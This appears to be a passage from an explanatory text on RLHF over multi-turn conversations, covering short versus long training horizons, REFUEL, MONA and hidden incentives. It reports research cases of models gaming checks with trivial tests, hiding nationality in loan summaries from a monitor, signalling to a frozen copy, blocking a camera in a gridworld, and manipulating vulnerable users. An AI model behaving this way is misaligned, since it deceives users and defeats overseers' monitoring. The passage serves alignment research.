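Suppose someone asks how to reset a router without naming the model, and the two common models need different instructions. If the policy guesses, it is right half the time, so a guess is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that if the policy asks which model the person has, 80 per cent of people reply and get the right instructions, while the rest give up. Asking is then worth 0.8. A rater who judges only the response on the screen might give the question 0.2 because it has not solved the problem yet, and training on that rater's scores would teach the policy to guess.

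*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should compare finished conversations instead of single responses. One of its examples is a clarifying question. A rater who sees only the question can't know how the user will react or whether the policy will use the answer well. Another is a seller whose opening price looks too high by itself but leads to a better sale. The problem extends to agents that use tools, because an early action such as editing a file changes what the agent finds later.

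The bandit formulation allows clarifying questions. A policy trained on single responses would learn to ask one if raters foresaw its benefit and scored it 0.8. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the training algorithm or the rater should account for later turns. This is difficult for raters because a question's value depends on the policy as well as the user. Asking is useless if the policy then ignores the answer, so the right score for the question changes as the policy improves.

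### Whole responses as actions in a longer episode

A turn-level MDP keeps the whole response as the action but lets the episode continue after it. The state is the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message:

$$s_h = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$$

The policy writes a response $y_h$, and the user's next message $x_{h+1}$ comes from a distribution $T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$. After $H$ turns, the whole conversation receives one score. When $H = 1$, this setup is the contextual bandit.

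Unlike transitions in the token-level MDP, the user's reply to each response is random. A conversation therefore can't be reduced to a single choice, because the best second response depends on what the user says after the first.

The KL penalty extends easily from single responses to whole conversations. The probability of a conversation is the product of the policy's probabilities for its responses and the user's probabilities for their messages. Dividing this by the corresponding product for the reference model cancels the user's probabilities. Shani and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions over conversations is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each turn, so developers can apply the penalty response by response without knowing how users choose their replies.

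### Training on whole conversations

To test the approach, Shani and colleagues built a simulation in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher isn't told in advance. For single-turn training, Gemini Ultra compared two possible responses at the same point by their likely effect on the rest of the conversation. For multi-turn training, it compared finished conversations. Gemini Ultra also judged the trained teachers, and chose multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF in 55 per cent of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter teacher and 82 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter one.

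Another version of single-turn training continued the conversation from each of the two responses and compared the endings. Multi-turn RLHF still won 59 per cent of comparisons against this version when a smaller model was the judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates based on such continuations become biased as the policy changes. The experiment used simulated students and automated judges, so it does not show that real students would learn more from multi-turn training.

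Developers often simplify training on conversations by treating the earlier turns as a long prompt and training only the last response. The bandit formulation then applies unchanged, but the earlier turns come from a dataset, and another model may have written them. In use, the policy has to continue conversations that contain its own earlier responses, including its mistakes. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this mismatch covariate shift.

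Their method, REFUEL, extends REBEL, which matches changes in log-odds to differences in score. The program starts a conversation with the current policy, stops at a random turn and samples two responses, $y$ and $y'$. It continues both conversations to the end, scores them, and adjusts the policy so that

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s_h)}\right) \approx r(\text{conversation with } y) - r(\text{conversation with } y')$$

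where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\eta$ the step size. The difference on the right is an unbiased but noisy estimate of how much better $y$ is in the long run. Obtaining it requires returning to the same point twice, which is easy with a simulated user but impossible with a real one.

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in conversations with a 70-billion-parameter one that played the user. The table shows, for REFUEL and three versions of REBEL, the percentage of 500 test conversations in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the starting one.

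| Source of earlier turns | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Dataset | Any | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Current policy | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Current policy | Any (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The ordinary shortcut gave the best first responses but had lost its advantage by the fifth turn. Changing either the source of the earlier turns or the choice of turns to train raised the average by about 2.7 points, and changing both raised it by 5.1. Each percentage in the table has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 10-point gap between the shortcut and REFUEL at turn 5 is much better evidence than the smaller differences. At that turn, training only the last response on the policy's own conversations did nearly as well as REFUEL, so much of the late benefit may come from training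 on realistic conversations rather than from accounting for later turns.

A second test supports this reading. Gao and colleagues took all the user's questions from a dataset, so the policy's responses could not change them. REFUEL still did best, with a win rate of 79.6 per cent on reasoning tasks, compared with 70.4 per cent for the shortcut. Training any turn on the dataset's conversations gave a win rate of only 34.4 per cent, so counting later rewards does not reliably help when the earlier turns are unrealistic.

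### Agents that act over many turns

Longer tasks make credit assignment harder. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to play simulated slot machines for 50 turns. At each turn, the model saw the average payout of each arm so far, reasoned in text and chose an arm. Although a single pull is a bandit action, the whole game is a sequential task because each pull also provides information for later choices.

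They used PPO with separate discount factors and GAE settings for tokens and turns. With a single λ of 0.95 for every token, hardly any credit would pass back through a long turn, and a separate setting for turns avoids this.

Chen and colleagues compared training on the actual payouts with training on a reward of 1 whenever the model chose the same arm as an upper confidence bound algorithm. The second reward gave the most consistent gains. It depends only on the current choice, and the algorithm handles the balance between immediate payouts and information for later turns. Both kinds of training improved the average result, and the trained models still performed well in games six times as long as those used in training. But they were more likely than the original models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Optimising the total over 50 turns had rewarded quick exploitation,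 which could reduce the total payout in a longer game.

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a turn-level MDP for a different purpose. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against itself, and tested whether its reasoning improved elsewhere. All of a player's responses in a game start with the same advantage, based on the result. GPT-4 then rates the reasoning. Its ratings reduce the advantage if the reasoning applies only to that game and add a bonus if it develops over the turns. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 10 to 20 per cent, or three more problems out of 30. On another competition, the model scored 50 per cent before training, 45 after training on game results alone, and 60 with the full method. Longer episodes alone did not produce the gain, which seems to depend on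 the ratings of the reasoning.

Multi-turn training is now common in research, but the single response remains the textbook case. Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey still defines an episode as one response, from its first token to its last. Marek and Ryabinin describe training systems that handle coding tasks lasting hours or days. A survey of published methods can't show what share of training at the largest laboratories uses episodes that long.

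### Why a short horizon might be safer

An objective that counts later rewards encourages any response that increases them, whether or not the user benefits. Suppose an honest response earns 0.6 and does not change the user, so the next response also earns 0.6. A flattering response earns only 0.5, but it makes the user easier to please, and the next response earns 0.9. Flattery then earns 1.4 in total and honesty 1.2, so training on the total favours flattery, whereas training on single responses favours honesty.

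The flattery and the clarifying question about the router both earn a lower reward now and a higher one later, so training encourages them only if its horizon is long enough to include the later reward. To encourage the question without the flattery, training needs some other way to judge what happens later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose using an overseer's judgement. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the policy learns to choose the action that maximises

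$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards never count towards the present action. In the router example, an overseer who understands why the question helps could approve it. The policy would gain nothing from a long-term scheme that the overseer didn't understand.

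Farquhar and colleagues make this precise using control incentives. A policy has a control incentive over a quantity if directly controlling that quantity could increase the policy's objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action carries a control incentive over all later states and rewards. The paper proves that under MONA the incentive covers only the present state, reward and approval, because later rewards do not appear in the objective for the present action. The policy still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

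When each step is a whole response, developers who use MONA deliberately treat a sequential task as a contextual bandit. Earlier responses change later prompts, but training gives the earlier responses no credit for that effect.

### How MONA performed

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA by training a Gemini 1.5 Flash model on two tasks, each with two responses. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training credited the first response with the reward for the second.

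In the first task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these easily but did badly on better tests that the model never saw. Averaged over ten training runs, MONA led to lower training reward but better programs. The researchers initially prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the task less like ordinary training.

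In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's reward fell sharply, while the reward of the model trained with MONA hardly changed. The MONA model's decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing the applicant's nationality.

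The third test was a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in, which raises its score if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not. With noise added to the approval, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

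MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In one variation, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the summary's tone. This finding conflicts with the advice to judge a response by how the conversation turns out. Judging by outcomes gives a more accurate estimate of a response's effect on the final reward, but that estimate includes effects the overseer would not have approved.

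MONA's main drawback is that the policy can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they considered the risks still limited and monitoring sufficient.

MONA also does not address errors that the policy can exploit in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the expected tests and returned the stored answers. MONA's protection so depends heavily on what counts as a step. If developers treat an agent's whole day of work as one action, the objective has the form of a bandit problem, but the policy can still learn to prepare in the morning for a reward in the evening. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps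 no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### Does the horizon stay short in practice?

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that change their own future inputs. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and it is hidden if the learner still does not learn the behaviour. Standard RLHF gives no incentive to influence later prompts, because responses cannot affect them. The incentive is present when a system learns from live users, and a short horizon can hide it but not remove it.

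In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) trained an agent to follow instructions in a cooperative card game. People typed instructions and pressed a button to approve or disapprove as the agent moved. The training objective counted only the immediate reward for each action. Over 11 rounds of use and retraining, the agent's accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points, and users' adaptation to the agent did not explain all of the gain. A bandit method can therefore work even when people change their behaviour in response to the agent.

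But people in this experiment often waited several moves before judging, so the program gave an unrated action the rating of the next rated one, up to eight actions later. This helped the agent learn and caused no reported harm. It also meant that an action could get credit for something that happened afterwards, even though the objective ignored later rewards.

Krueger and colleagues found that selection between learners can also reveal a hidden incentive. In their test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its previous choice:

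| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then trained many such agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the copying favoured cooperators. In large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, although every REINFORCE update still used only the immediate reward.

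Q-learning, another short-sighted algorithm, failed without any such selection. It estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last choice, so its estimate for cooperating came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation.

Moving the agents between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in these tests, because each investment then benefited another agent. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where selection between learners made users' interests change faster and further.

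The models were tiny, and the simulations were designed to include the relevant effects. But developers of language models also select between trained systems. If a company keeps the chatbot that brings the most users back after a month, it is selecting for long-term influence on users, even if it trained each candidate only on single responses.

### Manipulation that pays at once

A short horizon does little to prevent manipulation that earns an immediate reward. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

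A contextual bandit can learn this kind of distinction because the best action can differ between contexts. If a vulnerable user rewards a manipulative response straight away, the policy can learn to manipulate without planning ahead. Such behaviour is also easy to miss, because a test with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable ones. The experiment used simulated users, so it does not show how often real people would reward manipulation.

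### What training rewards and what the model does

The MONA theorem concerns what training rewards, but a trained model may still do things that training did not reward. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, a model trained only on single responses can ask a useful question or pursue an aim over several turns, because its pretraining text contains people doing both. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might exploit rewards over several steps without an incentive from reinforcement learning, for example because of a "character" that developers had given it. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish removing the incentive for a behaviour from prohibiting it, since the behaviour may still occur incidentally.

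An incentive can also exist for some time before a model acts on it. In the news simulation, selection between learners increased the shift in users only among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy. In the loan task, ordinary training first produced a trick that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision. The model found a more profitable trick, which depended on both, only later.
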